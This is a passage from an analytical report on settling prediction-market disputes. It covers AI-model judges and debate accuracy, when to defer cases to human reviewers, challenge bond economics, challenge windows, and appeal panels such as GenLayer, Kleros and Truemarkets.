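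### Why debate between the models did worse

Kota also tested a version in which the models debated. Each model answered, read the other two models' anonymized reasoning, and then kept or changed its answer. The majority final answer became the verdict. Debate was less accurate than any single model working alone, at 76.11%. On the 1,170 questions that both methods completed, independent voting was right and debate wrong 117 times, while the reverse happened 37 times.

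Kota argues that wrong answers spread by persuasion. A model that is confidently wrong writes a convincing argument, and a model that was right changes its answer. In arithmetic, a model can check each step of an argument, and Kota cites an earlier experiment in which debate raised accuracy from about 70% to 95%. But no calculation can show whether buses count as traffic, so a bad argument may be as convincing as a good one. The OpenAI model seems to fit this explanation because it abandoned 26 correct answers during the debate and corrected only 16 wrong ones.

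But Kota's own counts show that persuasion can explain very little of the drop. The three models changed their answers 88 times, 45 times from right to wrong and 43 times from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers.

Most of the extra errors in the debate version arose before the debate began. In the first round, the models agreed on 1,002 questions and were wrong on 198 of them. When they worked independently, they agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on 114. The difference of 84 errors is enough to account for the entire 81-error gap between debate and a simple majority vote.

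The prompt may be responsible. Kota describes the first round as identical to the independent version, but the printed instructions differ. The debate prompt included instructions to decide "based only on the evidence provided" and to reason in detailed steps, which could have made the models answer No more often when the sources contained little evidence. Running both versions with the same prompt would show whether the prompt is the cause.

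The experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate makes a judge worse, but it gives a designer no reason to add debate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also warns that debate between agents may reduce accuracy.

Debate can also hide the disagreement that should send a case to people. In 58 cases, the models disagreed at first but agreed after the debate, and the answer they agreed on was right only 57% of the time. A system that treated these answers as unanimous would close cases in which the AI did little better than a coin toss. Designers who use debate should use the first-round votes to decide whether to send a case to people.

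### How many cases to send to people

If the AI closes all 1,189 cases by majority vote, it makes about 203 errors (197 with the confidence-weighted vote). If it closes only the 563 unanimous, high-confidence cases, it makes about 12 errors and sends the other 626 to people. The benefit depends on how accurate those people are. If they decide a share *h* of those cases correctly, the total number of errors is about 12 + 626 × (1 − *h*).

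A cheaper policy is to send only the 211 split cases. The AI then closes every unanimous case and makes 114 errors, so the total is 114 + 211 × (1 − *h*). A reader can put in any value for *h*:

| Human accuracy (*h*) | Errors if people get 626 cases | Errors if people get 211 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 262 | 198 |
| 70% | 200 | 177 |
| 80% | 137 | 156 |
| 90% | 75 | 135 |
| 95% | 43 | 125 |

The AI would have been right on 435 of the 626 cases, or 69.5%, so people less accurate than that would make the outcomes worse. People who are right 70% of the time barely improve on the AI, and sending them only the split cases works better. Once people are right more than about 75% of the time, sending them all 626 cases produces the fewest errors.

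The table assumes that people are equally accurate on every case. They may do worse on the cases that confuse the models, because the rule may be ambiguous or the evidence thin. But they can also phone the city or find a source that the search engine missed.

The reader can also vary the cost of human review. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, one person would need about 136 hours to review 626 cases. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each review would cost $6.50, and all 626 would cost about $4,070.

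Reviewers with 95% accuracy would prevent about 160 errors, at a cost of roughly $25 per error prevented, while reviewers with 80% accuracy would prevent only 66, at about $62 each. A panel of five voters would cost five times as much as one reviewer, although its majority decision might be more accurate.

### The rule for deferring to a human

Research on "learning to defer" studies how a program should choose between its own answer and a human expert's. Mozannar and Sontag set out the basic rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) restates the rule as deferring if the expert is more likely to be right than the program's best answer.

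Human review also costs money. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) considers a program that can pass a case to a second, more expensive model, and shows that it should do so when the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost. The same reasoning works for people. If a wrong outcome does *L* dollars of harm, a review costs *c* dollars, and the AI is right with probability *m*, the designer should send the case to people when

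(*h* − *m*) × *L* > *c*.

If people are right 95% of the time and a wrong outcome does $100 of harm, a review is worth up to $37 for a split case and up to $20 for a unanimous case with lower confidence. People should review both groups if a review costs $6.50, only the split cases if it costs $25, and neither group if it costs $40.

Even a free human review of the unanimous, high-confidence cases would add errors on average. The AI made 12 errors in these 563 cases, while people with 95% accuracy would make about 28. The designer may still have reason to allow appeals in these cases, because an appeal with new evidence is a sign that the particular ruling is less reliable than average.

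The rule also implies that it should take less doubt to send a large market to people than a small one, because a mistake in a large market does more harm. If a wrong outcome does $400 of harm, as it might to Ana or Ben, a review is worth up to $78 even when the models agree with lower confidence.

The right value of *m* is hard to find. A model's stated confidence is not the same as its chance of being right. Among the split cases in Kota's test, accuracy was 56.5% when average confidence was high and 58.2% when it was lower. It is safer to use the accuracy of past rulings with similar agreement and confidence, checked on cases not used to set the cut-off.

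Rough estimates of the AI's and the voters' chances of error may be good enough. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, the loss from sending a case to the wrong decider is proportional to the difference between those chances, so mistakes matter little when the difference is small. But the estimates need updating, because reliability could change if experienced voters leave or a surge of cases makes everybody hurry. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time.

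### Sorting cases by type of question

A simpler approach is to let the AI close the types of questions it usually gets right. In Kota's test, the confidence-weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions and 79.4% of political questions, but only 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions and 58.0% of company questions.

Chainlink found a similar pattern when it tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes from markets with more than $100,000 each in trading volume. The model was right 89.3% of the time overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrencies and 84.3% on politics. It struggled to put events in order and to count them, for example in a market on whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Kota notes that Chainlink didn't exclude markets whose outcomes might have been in the model's training data, and that large markets get more press coverage.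 Both would make the model look more accurate than it would be on new, obscure markets.

Secondary accounts give several different figures for UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot. Kota's thesis puts its accuracy at about 90% in one chapter and about 78% in another, while *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* quotes 99.3% for sports and asset prices. UMA's own report of June 2025, which covers more than 3,000 markets, shows where the numbers come from:

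| Markets | Bot's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All types | about 78% |
| Resolved Yes or No, leaving out "too early" and 50:50 outcomes | 95% |
| Sports and asset prices | 99.3% |
| Whether or how often somebody says a phrase, leaving out "too early" | 72% |

The "upwards of 90%" figure comes from that report's opening summary. UMA repeats the 78% and 95% in a later post and adds that the first prototype reached only about 60%. For a judge, the 95% is less useful than the 78% because it leaves out the "too early" cases, which make up most of UMA's disputes.

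Results above 99% on sports markets don't justify letting the AI close all of them, because Lex would receive only the disputed ones, where its accuracy could be much lower. Sports accounted for 31.5% of the disputed Polymarket events that Wen and colleagues classified, ahead of politics at 20.4% and cryptocurrencies at 16.7%, though this may be because Polymarket hosts more sports markets. Models can't reliably predict disputes from a market's rule, so the system has to wait until after the event, when it has the evidence and the models' answers, to decide which cases the AI may close.

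### What newer models change

The models in the Kota, Chainlink and UMA tests are well behind today's best. Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, used newer models to resolve 1,499 questions on subjects such as regulation, court cases and financial markets. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. If they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer.

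The agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. A human expert checked a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. This is much lower than Kota's 17%, but the tests aren't directly comparable because Bosse and colleagues had already removed questions that their system hadn't rated as easy to resolve, and their agents could run their own searches.

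Two of the four errors were on questions the system should have cancelled because the required data didn't exist. The Gemini agents alone wouldn't have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions. All five cancellations came from Opus, which received only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. An AI judge may therefore rarely use an "undecided" option, and a designer should check how often it does.

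The newer agents also had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, with long PDF documents, and with confirming that an obscure event had not happened. For example, the Gemini agents got a question wrong about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. They found no search results about additions, but that doesn't prove there were none.

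People could review any ruling that relies on the absence of reports, whether or not the AI judges disagree, unless the event would certainly have made the news. A designer can also draw out more disagreement by giving the agents different prompts. Two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while an agent with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on 100 to 102. Some of the extra disagreement may be noise, so the designer would have to check that it exposes more errors.

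Nobody appears to have published a test of how well the frontier models released in 2026 resolve markets. These models probably make fewer mistakes than older ones, but nobody knows how many of the remaining mistakes they share.

### Using both triggers

Objections can catch some errors that models share. Anyone who had watched Glen Powell host the show could have corrected all three models with a single link, and a trader who had bet on Yes would have had a reason to do it. Flagging doubtful cases automatically is more useful in markets that are small or split among many small holders, where no one may lose enough from a wrong ruling to appeal.

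A designer could therefore keep every ruling open to appeal and also send doubtful ones to people automatically. If Lex consisted of three models and only one of them counted buses as traffic, the bridge market would go straight to the human oracles. Ana wouldn't have to notice the ruling within an hour or put up a bond. But she and Ben would wait up to three days for the vote, and someone other than the appellant would have to pay the voters, perhaps the market's creator or everyone who trades in it.

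Neither trigger catches an error when all the models confidently give the same wrong answer and the market is too small for anyone to contest the result. People could review a random sample of closed cases to estimate how common such errors are, but wrong payouts outside the sample would still stand.

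## Setting the price and the time limit of a challenge

Traders will correct a wrong ruling only if a challenge is worth its price and they have time to file it. The designer controls both by choosing the size of the bond, what happens to it afterwards, and the length of the challenge window.

### When a challenge pays

In Rain, a party whose challenge succeeds gets the bond back and nothing more. Let *B* be the bond, *G* the amount the party gains if the ruling flips, and *p* the chance that it flips. The challenge earns *G* with probability *p* and otherwise costs *B*, so it pays on average when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*B*. That rearranges to

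*p* > *B* / (*B* + *G*).

In the bridge market, Ana's shares pay $400 if the human oracles reverse Lex's ruling, so *G* is $400, regardless of what she paid for them. With a $20 bond, she should appeal if the chance of a reversal is greater than 20/420, or about 4.8%.

Rain's bond is 0.1% of the market, up to a maximum of $1,000, and an appeal costs the same as a dispute. In a $1 million market, where the bond just reaches the maximum, someone with $50,000 at stake can expect to gain by filing if their chance of winning is above about 2%, while someone with $20 at stake needs a chance of about 98%. An observer who owns no shares never gains, because winning only returns the bond.

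Traders with large losing positions will therefore appeal too often. With a 5% chance of winning, the $50,000 holder's appeal is worth $1,550 on average (0.05 × $50,000 − 0.95 × $1,000), although it usually fails and makes every other trader wait for the vote.

Small holders have the opposite problem. Suppose 500 people each have $20 at stake and a challenge has a 60% chance of succeeding. On average, the group would gain $5,600, but anyone who filed the challenge alone would lose $388, so each holder would prefer that someone else pay for it.

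Large holders can also wait for each other to file. If a trader believes there is a probability *s* that somebody else will file, their own filing adds only (1 − *s*)*G* to what they could expect anyway, and the minimum chance becomes *B* / (*B* + (1 − *s*)*G*). For the $50,000 holder, a 90% belief that somebody else will file raises the minimum chance from 2% to about 17%. If several holders reason this way, the window may close before any of them files.

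For small holders, a first dispute is harder to justify than an appeal after losing one. Rain Trade promises to return the first bond if the final ruling sides with the disputer, so an appeal can recover that bond as well as win the shares. A person with $20 at stake who has just lost a $1,000 dispute breaks even on an appeal with about a 50% chance of winning (1,000/2,020).

### What Rain's bond is a percentage of

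Rain Trade calculates the 0.1% bond from the market's total volume, while Rain's architecture documentation uses "pool funds". Volume counts the same dollar each time it is traded, whereas pool funds are the money the market currently holds. If a market with $1 million in volume holds $200,000, the bond is $1,000 based on volume and $200 based on pool funds. At $200, the person with $20 at stake needs a 91% chance of winning, and the person with $50,000 needs only 0.4%.

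HackenProof's *Dispute Fee Calculation Error*, a bug report on an earlier version of the code, quotes Rain's whitepaper as basing the fee on "market volume", but the code it prints uses the pool's funds. The report also claims that the code charged 1% instead of 0.1%, which matches the printed formula of multiplying the funds by 10 and dividing by 1,000. HackenProof's *Dispute Bond Cap Hardcoded to 6-Decimals Breaks Protocol for Non-Stablecoin Base Tokens* alleges an error in the $1,000 cap. According to Hacken, V2 has a function that calculates the dispute fee, so a party can check the actual price before filing.

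### Paying successful challengers

UMA gives the winner of a dispute part of the loser's bond. In the example from UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, each side deposits $10,000. The winner receives $15,000, and UMA keeps the other $5,000.

On Polymarket, each side typically deposits $750. UMA's *Approved Collateral Types* lists a $250 fee for bonds in USDC, a dollar-pegged token, and Polymarket's version of the oracle deducts this fee before splitting the rest. If the same fee applies to pUSD, the token Polymarket now uses to quote bonds, the winner earns $250, half of the remaining $500. An older Polymarket help page gives the reward as "half the disputer's bond", which would be $375 if "bond" means the whole deposit.

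With a reward *R*, a challenge pays when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *G* + *R*). On Polymarket, an observer with nothing at stake now profits on average if their chance of winning is above 75% (750/1,000). This threshold is useful because it gives watchdogs a reason to challenge, but only when they are fairly sure. Raising the bond hardly changes the threshold. If the winner always receives half of the loser's bond, an observer needs a two-thirds chance of winning whether the bond is $100 or $10,000.

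A larger bond gives watchdogs more reason to look for errors because it pays more for each one they find. If one report in 100 is wrong, a watchdog who checks them all earns at most $2.50 per report on average, but a careful check costs about $6.50, the earlier estimate for one human review. Watchdogs will therefore examine only reports that look suspicious, and checking will pay less as reports become more accurate.

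A reward also doesn't help people who can't afford the deposit. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* describes Garrick Wilhelm, a trader in British Columbia who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders argued over whether it counted. To file a challenge himself, Wilhelm would have needed to deposit more than he had bet. A Polymarket spokeswoman says in the same article that only 0.2% of the platform's contracts trigger a vote. This doesn't show that the deposit is set at the right level, because an excessive deposit would also keep the percentage low.

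UMA withholds part of the losing bond so that dishonest reporters can't challenge their own reports for free. A dishonest reporter who sees an honest challenge coming could challenge their own report first from another account. If the winner received the entire losing bond, the reporter would get all the money back and could try again. With part of the bond withheld, each attempt costs the reporter $5,000 in UMA's example.

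Rain's terms make this trick easier because a failed disputer's bond goes to the first reporter. A reporter who disputes their own false report and loses therefore gets the bond back. The disputer can also submit evidence to Lex. In a market with manual reporting, a dishonest reporter could file a dispute within seconds, support it with weak evidence, and let Lex confirm the false report. Anyone who objected after that would have to appeal. Withholding part of the bond would make the trick cost money, and letting later objectors add evidence to an open dispute would make it less likely to work.

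Rewards can also attract challenges to results that are correct. On Polymarket, the challenger collects the reward if the voters decide that the report was "too early", even if the reported result is true. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes reports, made before NASCAR had finished its inspections, that the driver Denny Hamlin had won a race. NASCAR confirmed his win at 8:26 p.m., and challengers filed their disputes at 8:27. The voters unanimously ruled "too early", and the reporter lost roughly $30,000, according to posts by a trader known as Domer.

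Penalties like this make reporting unattractive. According to PolymarketGuide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, a successful report usually earns $5. A reporter who risks $750 to earn $5 has to be 99.3% sure to break even, leaving aside what they might win in a dispute. PolymarketGuide's *Securing the Oracle* says two reporters lost a combined $32,250 in disputes, equal to 43 standard bonds.

A designer can instead try to prevent careless reports without changing the price of a challenge. *Reducing Proposal Disputes Through a Dual-Token Proposal Structure*, a proposal on UMA's forum, would make reporters pay UMA's fee in UMA tokens, for example 250 UMA plus a $500 bond. According to the proposal, the number of disputes had tripled in a year, though the share of reports disputed had stayed flat or fallen. Needing UMA tokens might slow down people who race to report first, but it would also exclude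 careful reporters who don't want to buy them.

### Pooling the bond

Small holders could share the cost of a challenge. Arbitrum, the blockchain Rain runs on, allows this in BoLD, its system for settling disputes over the chain's history. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* lists proposed bonds totaling 1,110 ether to fully resolve a dispute, which very few people could post alone.

Fifty people who each have $20 at stake in the $1 million Rain market could cover the $1,000 bond by contributing $20 each. Each could then expect to gain if the challenge had more than a 50% chance of success, compared with 98% for one of them posting the whole bond alone. The contract could refund everyone if the pool didn't reach its target in time.

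People who contribute nothing would receive the same payout if the challenge succeeded, so each person would still prefer that others pay. To counteract this, the contract could reward contributors out of the loser's bond. It would also need to give 50 strangers enough time to notice the ruling and decide whether to join. Pooling helps least in a market with only a few small holders, and without a reward it doesn't help a watchdog at all.

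### Raising the bond at each step

Rain requires the same bond for an AI ruling as for a human vote, although running a model costs far less than asking a group of people to study a case. A designer could set a low bond for the first dispute and a higher one for the appeal. Small holders could then get a ruling from Lex even if they couldn't afford to appeal it.

Truemarkets, another prediction market, raises the price of a challenge at each step because, the company reasons, each step uses more resources than the last. A council rules on disputes first. According to Truemarkets' *Bonds and Slashing*, contesting the council's decision requires a $5,000 bond and sends the case to a vote by holders of the platform's TRUE token.

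The table gives the minimum chance of success at which a challenge pays under each set of terms, assuming that the loser forfeits the bond and the Polymarket reward is $250.

| Terms | $50,000 at stake | $20 at stake | Nothing at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, $1,000 bond | 2.0% | 98.0% | Never pays |
| Polymarket, $750 bond plus reward | 1.5% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Truemarkets, $5,000 bond | 9.1% | 99.6% | Never pays |

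The higher bond deters some weak appeals by large losers but shuts out nearly everyone else. Truemarkets reduces this problem by letting the voters return the bond to someone who loses an appeal made in good faith. If unsuccessful appellants forfeit the bond only a fraction *f* of the time, the minimum chance of winning that justifies an appeal falls to *fB* / (*fB* + *G*). For someone with $5,000 at stake, it drops from 50% to about 17% when one in five forfeits. But the voters then have to judge the party's motives as well as the facts, and a wealthy party acting in bad faith can usually pay for a plausible argument.

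Truemarkets has one more step, in which randomly chosen people called attesters can review the token holders' decision. Only a wallet that controls 250,000 TRUE tokens, or equivalent voting power, can start this review, so a trader with less can't start one, however strong their evidence. In the protocol's early phase, the wallet doesn't have to post a bond.

Reality.eth, an oracle that other programs can use, raises the price of a challenge with every answer. Anyone can answer a question by depositing a bond, and anyone can post a different answer by depositing at least twice the previous bond. Each answer restarts the time limit, and the latest answer becomes final when the time runs out. Until then, a participant can pay an arbitrator to decide the case.

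Reality.eth's *White paper* works through an example with a bounty of 100. Alice gives the right answer with a bond of 1, and Bob gives a wrong one with 2. Alice repeats her answer with 4, and Bob repeats his with 8. Charlie then backs Alice's answer with 16, Dave backs Bob's with 32, and Charlie backs Alice's again with 64, which becomes the final answer. Bob loses 10 and Dave loses 32. Charlie gains 136, including the bounty, and Alice gains 6, partly from a fee that Charlie owes her for taking over her answer.

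Someone with good information and little money can therefore start a correction and let a richer person finish it. But the richer person has to answer in time, and earns most of the profit. If the bidding starts at $20, the tenth answer requires at least $10,240. Alice could instead pay the arbitrator's fee, but she may not be able to afford that either. The arbitrator matters even in cases it never hears, because people who raise their bonds are ultimately betting on how it would rule.

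### Matching the bond to the money at stake

If the bond were proportional to each challenger's own stake, large holders could avoid most of it by filing from a second account. Suppose the bond were 10% of the possible gain. The $50,000 holder would post $5,000 and the $20 holder would post $2, and both would need about a 9% chance of success to break even. But the large holder could move $20 worth of shares to a second account and file from there for $2. A successful challenge changes the outcome for the whole market, so the other $49,980 would benefit too.

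Rain avoids this problem in markets of up to $1 million by tying the bond to the size of the market. Above that, the bond stays at $1,000. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. Without a cap, challenging the result of a $345 million market under Rain's formula would require a bond of $345,000. A person with $50,000 at stake would then need an 87% chance of winning to break even, and small holders could never raise the money. With the cap, the bond is so small relative to the largest positions that it deters almost nobody who holds one.

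It is probably better to base the bond on what a failed challenge costs other people. If $1 million is locked up for three days and could otherwise earn 4% a year, the delay costs about $330. Rain's $1,000 bond would cover that and leave $670, enough for about 100 reviews at $6.50 each. But if $50 million is locked up for five days, the delay alone costs about $27,000. Most people with a legitimate complaint couldn't afford a bond that size, so if the bond is to cover the delay in very large markets, challengers need to pool their money or get outside funding.

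### How long the window should stay open

UMA's default window is two hours, and the company generally advises against a shorter one. Rain's documented window is one hour. UMA suggests two hours for frequent, simple questions with less money at stake, and a longer window, even a day or more, for cases such as insurance claims, where payouts are large, rare and need careful thought.

A short challenge window fails when nobody checks the market in time. If five people each have a 30% chance of checking in any given hour, the chance that none of them checks is 17% for a one-hour window and about 3% for a two-hour window. These figures assume that people check independently, which is optimistic for a local market at night, when all five may be asleep.

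PolymarketGuide makes the same point about an incorrectly resolved Polymarket contract on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers. It says the system works quickly, "assuming someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals." After two hours without a challenge, nobody can reopen the result.

A longer challenge window costs little in interest. At 4% a year, an extra hour on $1 million costs about $4.60, and an extra 12 hours about $55. The bigger drawbacks are probably that customers get impatient and reporters' bonds are tied up for longer. A reporter with $7,500 can back ten Polymarket reports at a time, which allows up to 120 reports a day with a two-hour window but only ten with a 24-hour window.

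Winners who need their money sooner could sell their shares at a small discount to somebody willing to wait. UMA recommends a similar arrangement for other applications. In Across, for example, a service that moves funds between blockchains, "relayers" pay users almost immediately and collect from the protocol hours later. If winners can find such buyers, a market can keep a long window without making everybody wait, although sellers in a disputed market would have to accept a much lower price.

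The challenge window can differ between markets. *UMIP-189*, a UMA governance proposal, introduced an oracle contract whose managers can change the bond and window for a single question before anyone reports an answer. They could give a $60 million market a day and leave a football result at two hours. They should announce the settings before trading starts, for the same reason that a designer should fix the AI judge's prompt in advance.

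### Challenges filed to cause delay

A losing party may benefit from the delay a challenge causes, even if the challenge has no chance of success. If *D* is the profit from delay, a challenge without a reward is profitable when *pG* + *D* > (1 − *p*)*B*. When *D* exceeds the bond *B*, the challenge is profitable even at *p* = 0.

On Polymarket, shares can keep trading during a dispute. If a challenge pushes the winning shares down to 95 cents, the challenger can buy them, lose the dispute, and collect a dollar for each. A gain of 5 cents a share on 15,000 shares recovers the $750 bond, and the gain on any further shares is profit. This works only if other traders take the challenge seriously enough to sell, but a real ambiguity in the market's rule would help convince them.

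Delay costs even less if one person controls both sides of the dispute. According to a comment in UMA's code, reproduced in Vulners (2022), the contract "burns" part of the losing bond so that a larger bond always makes delay more expensive, even in this case. Someone who both reports and challenges on Polymarket deposits $1,500 and gets $1,000 back, so the delay costs $500. Under Rain's terms, the same person could get their whole deposit back.

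Reality.eth has a weaker defence, because the losing bonds go to other participants. Someone who posts bonds on both sides can recover their own money if their last answer becomes final. But the bond doubles with each answer, which limits how long they can continue. With a one-hour clock and a first bond of $20, ten answers delay the result by at most ten hours and tie up $20,460.

### Polymarket's second report

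Polymarket also makes delay harder by not letting the first challenge force a vote. Under Polymarket's current rules, the process runs as follows:

1. A reporter deposits a bond, typically $750, and proposes an outcome. Anyone then has two hours to challenge it with an equal bond.
2. After a challenge, somebody can submit a fresh report with its own two-hour window. If nobody challenges that report, the market resolves.
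3. If somebody does, a debate of 24 to 48 hours follows, and then UMA's token holders vote for about 48 hours.

Rain also holds a human vote only after a second objection, but the first leads to an AI ruling instead of another report. Polymarket's approach works well when a report is disputed for coming too early. If someone reports the bridge open a day before it reopens, a challenge blocks the payout, and a second report the next day can settle the market without a vote.

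The reset saves traders time, but according to OpenZeppelin (2026), voters must still rule on the challenged report. Their vote decides who gets those bonds but no longer binds the market. PolymarketGuide's *The Resolution Process* explains that the vote and the market can reach different results and both be right. The voters may find that the first report was too early, even though the second, made after the event, has already resolved the market.

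But an honest challenger has to keep watching, because if someone repeats a false report and nobody objects within two hours, the market pays out on it and the vote on the first report comes too late to help. A challenger who wants to be sure of a binding vote must be ready to post two bonds, $1,500 in total. That is a serious obstacle for a trader like Wilhelm but trivial for one with a very large position.

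One market was on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). Challengers disputed two reporters' answers of No, and the market, with more than $60 million in volume, went to a vote. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* mentions a trader who claimed to have lost $500,000. With that much at stake, paying for both challenges would make sense if the chance of changing the outcome were above about 0.3%. The challengers had a serious argument, since the sale took place before the deadline, but a bond this small would hardly have discouraged them even if their argument had been weak.

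The contracts for the newest version of Polymarket set no limit on how long a market can stay unresolved. OpenZeppelin warns that repeated "too early" rulings could keep a market open indefinitely unless the operators intervene. A designer who adopts the second report could therefore allow it only once and make the vote on any further challenge binding.

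## Choosing who hears the appeal

When Ana appeals Lex's ruling on the Calder Street bridge, somebody other than Lex has to decide the case. The designer could use more AI models, a small council of named people, jurors drawn at random, everyone who holds the system's token, or a professional arbitrator. Each option corrects different mistakes and gives a different group the chance to rig the result.

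### A larger panel of AI models

GenLayer is a blockchain whose contracts can use AI models to make judgments. Its validators, the computers that check transactions, run different models. According to GenLayer, a validator called the leader proposes a result, while the others compute their own answers and submit encrypted votes. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result and opens a window for appeals.

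Anyone can then appeal by posting a bond. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* sets out the steps:

1. New validators join the original group and decide whether to reopen the case.
2. If they reopen it, a new leader evaluates it again.
3. The original and new validators vote together on the new evaluation.
4. If the case is still unresolved, the number of validators doubles each round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part.

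Appellants who turn out to be right receive a reward, and the others may lose their bond. An appeal may also fail if there isn't enough money to pay for the computing.

Asking first whether to reopen the case can screen out weak appeals with little work. But keeping the original validators on the panel makes a wrong ruling harder to reverse. Suppose five validators unanimously ruled No on the bridge and the appeal brings in six more. If the original five vote as before, all six newcomers must vote Yes to form a majority of the 11. GenLayer's overview describes a "fresh" set of validators instead, which would avoid this problem.

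### What the jury theorem requires

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. Suppose the group has an odd number of members, *n*, and each is right with probability *p*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of

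C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger group does worse, and its accuracy approaches zero.

GenLayer mentions independence but leaves out the requirement that each member be right more than half the time. That requirement matters on appeal because appealed cases are likely to include many that are hard for the models. If most models answer that buses alone don't count as traffic, and the right reading is that they do, doubling the panel makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

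Independence is also doubtful when validators share models or sources. Suppose that in one case in ten, every validator relies on the same false report and gets the answer wrong. All three models failed on a similar share of questions in Kota's test. If each validator is still right 80% of the time overall, it must be right in about 89% of the remaining cases. The table compares this panel with one whose errors are all independent, and with one judging a type of case that each validator usually gets wrong.

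| Validators | Each right 80%, independent | Each right 80%, but all wrong together in one case out of ten | Each right 40%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 90% | 25% |
| 23 | 99.9% | 90% | 16% |

The shared error caps accuracy at 90%, however many validators join. Every other validator would repeat about nine in ten of the mistakes left by the first five, so appealing to more validators would correct few of them.

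Federico Ast, the founder of Kleros, argues for mixed panels in Wolters Kluwer's *The Predictive Path of Justice*. He cites research in which different AI models often reached opposite conclusions on the same legal case. Such disagreement is a good reason to use several models instead of one, but it doesn't make their errors independent. GenLayer's appeal is most useful when the first panel was unlucky, for example because a search failed or the draw favoured weak models.

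### A named council

Truemarkets selects and pays the members of the council that hears first disputes. According to Truemarkets' *Oracle Council*, the members also create the markets in the platform's early phase, based on users' suggestions. They therefore know what they meant by a question, but may be reluctant to admit that they worded it badly. The community can eject members it considers dishonest.

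The council can reverse an outcome or reset the market. It decides separately whether the reporter loses the bond, so it can correct an honest mistake without punishing the reporter.

A small group can gain experience and reach a decision quickly, but an attacker has only a few people to bribe. For this reason, Truemarkets allows appeals from its council to token holders, and then to attesters. Its *Enshrined Oracle* gives parties 12 hours to challenge the council's decision and another 12 to challenge the token holders' vote. The system picks 11 attesters at random from people with established reputations outside the platform, and replaces any who don't respond.

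Truemarkets expects the token holders to follow the council in most cases and the attesters to follow the token holders. It relies on the council for expertise and sees the higher tiers mainly as protection against collusion. This makes sense if the council knows more than the people above it. But voters who defer by habit won't catch the council's honest mistakes, and in Rain, an appeal would be pointless if voters deferred to Lex.

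The higher tiers don't always defer. An article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC describes a dispute at Trueo, a platform with the same tiers, about what a market's question meant by "token" and whether a stablecoin called pUSD counted. The council voted 3–2 that it did, so one member could have changed the outcome of the vote. One member of the majority admitted the wording was ambiguous but said pUSD's launch literally satisfied it. The token holders and attesters then overruled the council.

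### Jurors drawn at random

Kleros draws jurors from people who have staked its token, PNK, and a larger stake gives a better chance of selection. According to Nethermind's *Mechanism for curation of jurors*, anyone with enough stake can serve without revealing their identity or expertise. Jurors choose a specialised court, and each court has a written policy to guide them in ambiguous cases. The first jury can have as few as three members, according to Startup Societies' *Ulex Applications*. Each appeal goes to a larger jury, and after enough appeals the case can move to a higher court.

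Zeitgeist, a prediction-market platform, modelled its court on Kleros. Zeitgeist's *Decentralized Court* explains that the system draws units of stake, each worth 500 of its ZTG tokens and one vote. For appeal number *a*, it draws

2ᵃ × 31 + 2ᵃ − 1

units, which gives 31 votes at first and then 63, 127 and 255. One person can hold several of these votes, so 31 votes may come from far fewer than 31 people. Jurors vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, which stops them from copying each other. Anyone who doesn't vote or reveal loses the stake drawn for that case.

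A random draw makes bribery harder because an attacker doesn't know in advance whom to bribe. But the attacker can instead buy stake and hope to be drawn. If each draw is independent, a group with 30% of the stake would win a majority on a three-person jury about 22% of the time, but a majority of 31 votes only about 1% of the time.

In *Kleros*, a reply to critics, Sharma, a member of the cooperative behind the system, presents the chance of another appeal as the main defence. Jurors in every round gain or lose according to the final round's outcome, and nobody can predict who will sit in that round. Sharma agrees that collusion is easier in a small pool. Kleros reports more than 760 active jurors in 23 courts, or about 33 per court if each juror serves in only one.

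In Zeitgeist, a fourth appeal moves the case from the jurors to all ZTG holders, who can lock tokens behind an outcome. The outcome with the most tokens wins, and everyone gets their tokens back afterwards, even those who backed a losing outcome. A very large holder could therefore overrule the juries at little cost beyond the appeal bond.

### A vote of all token holders

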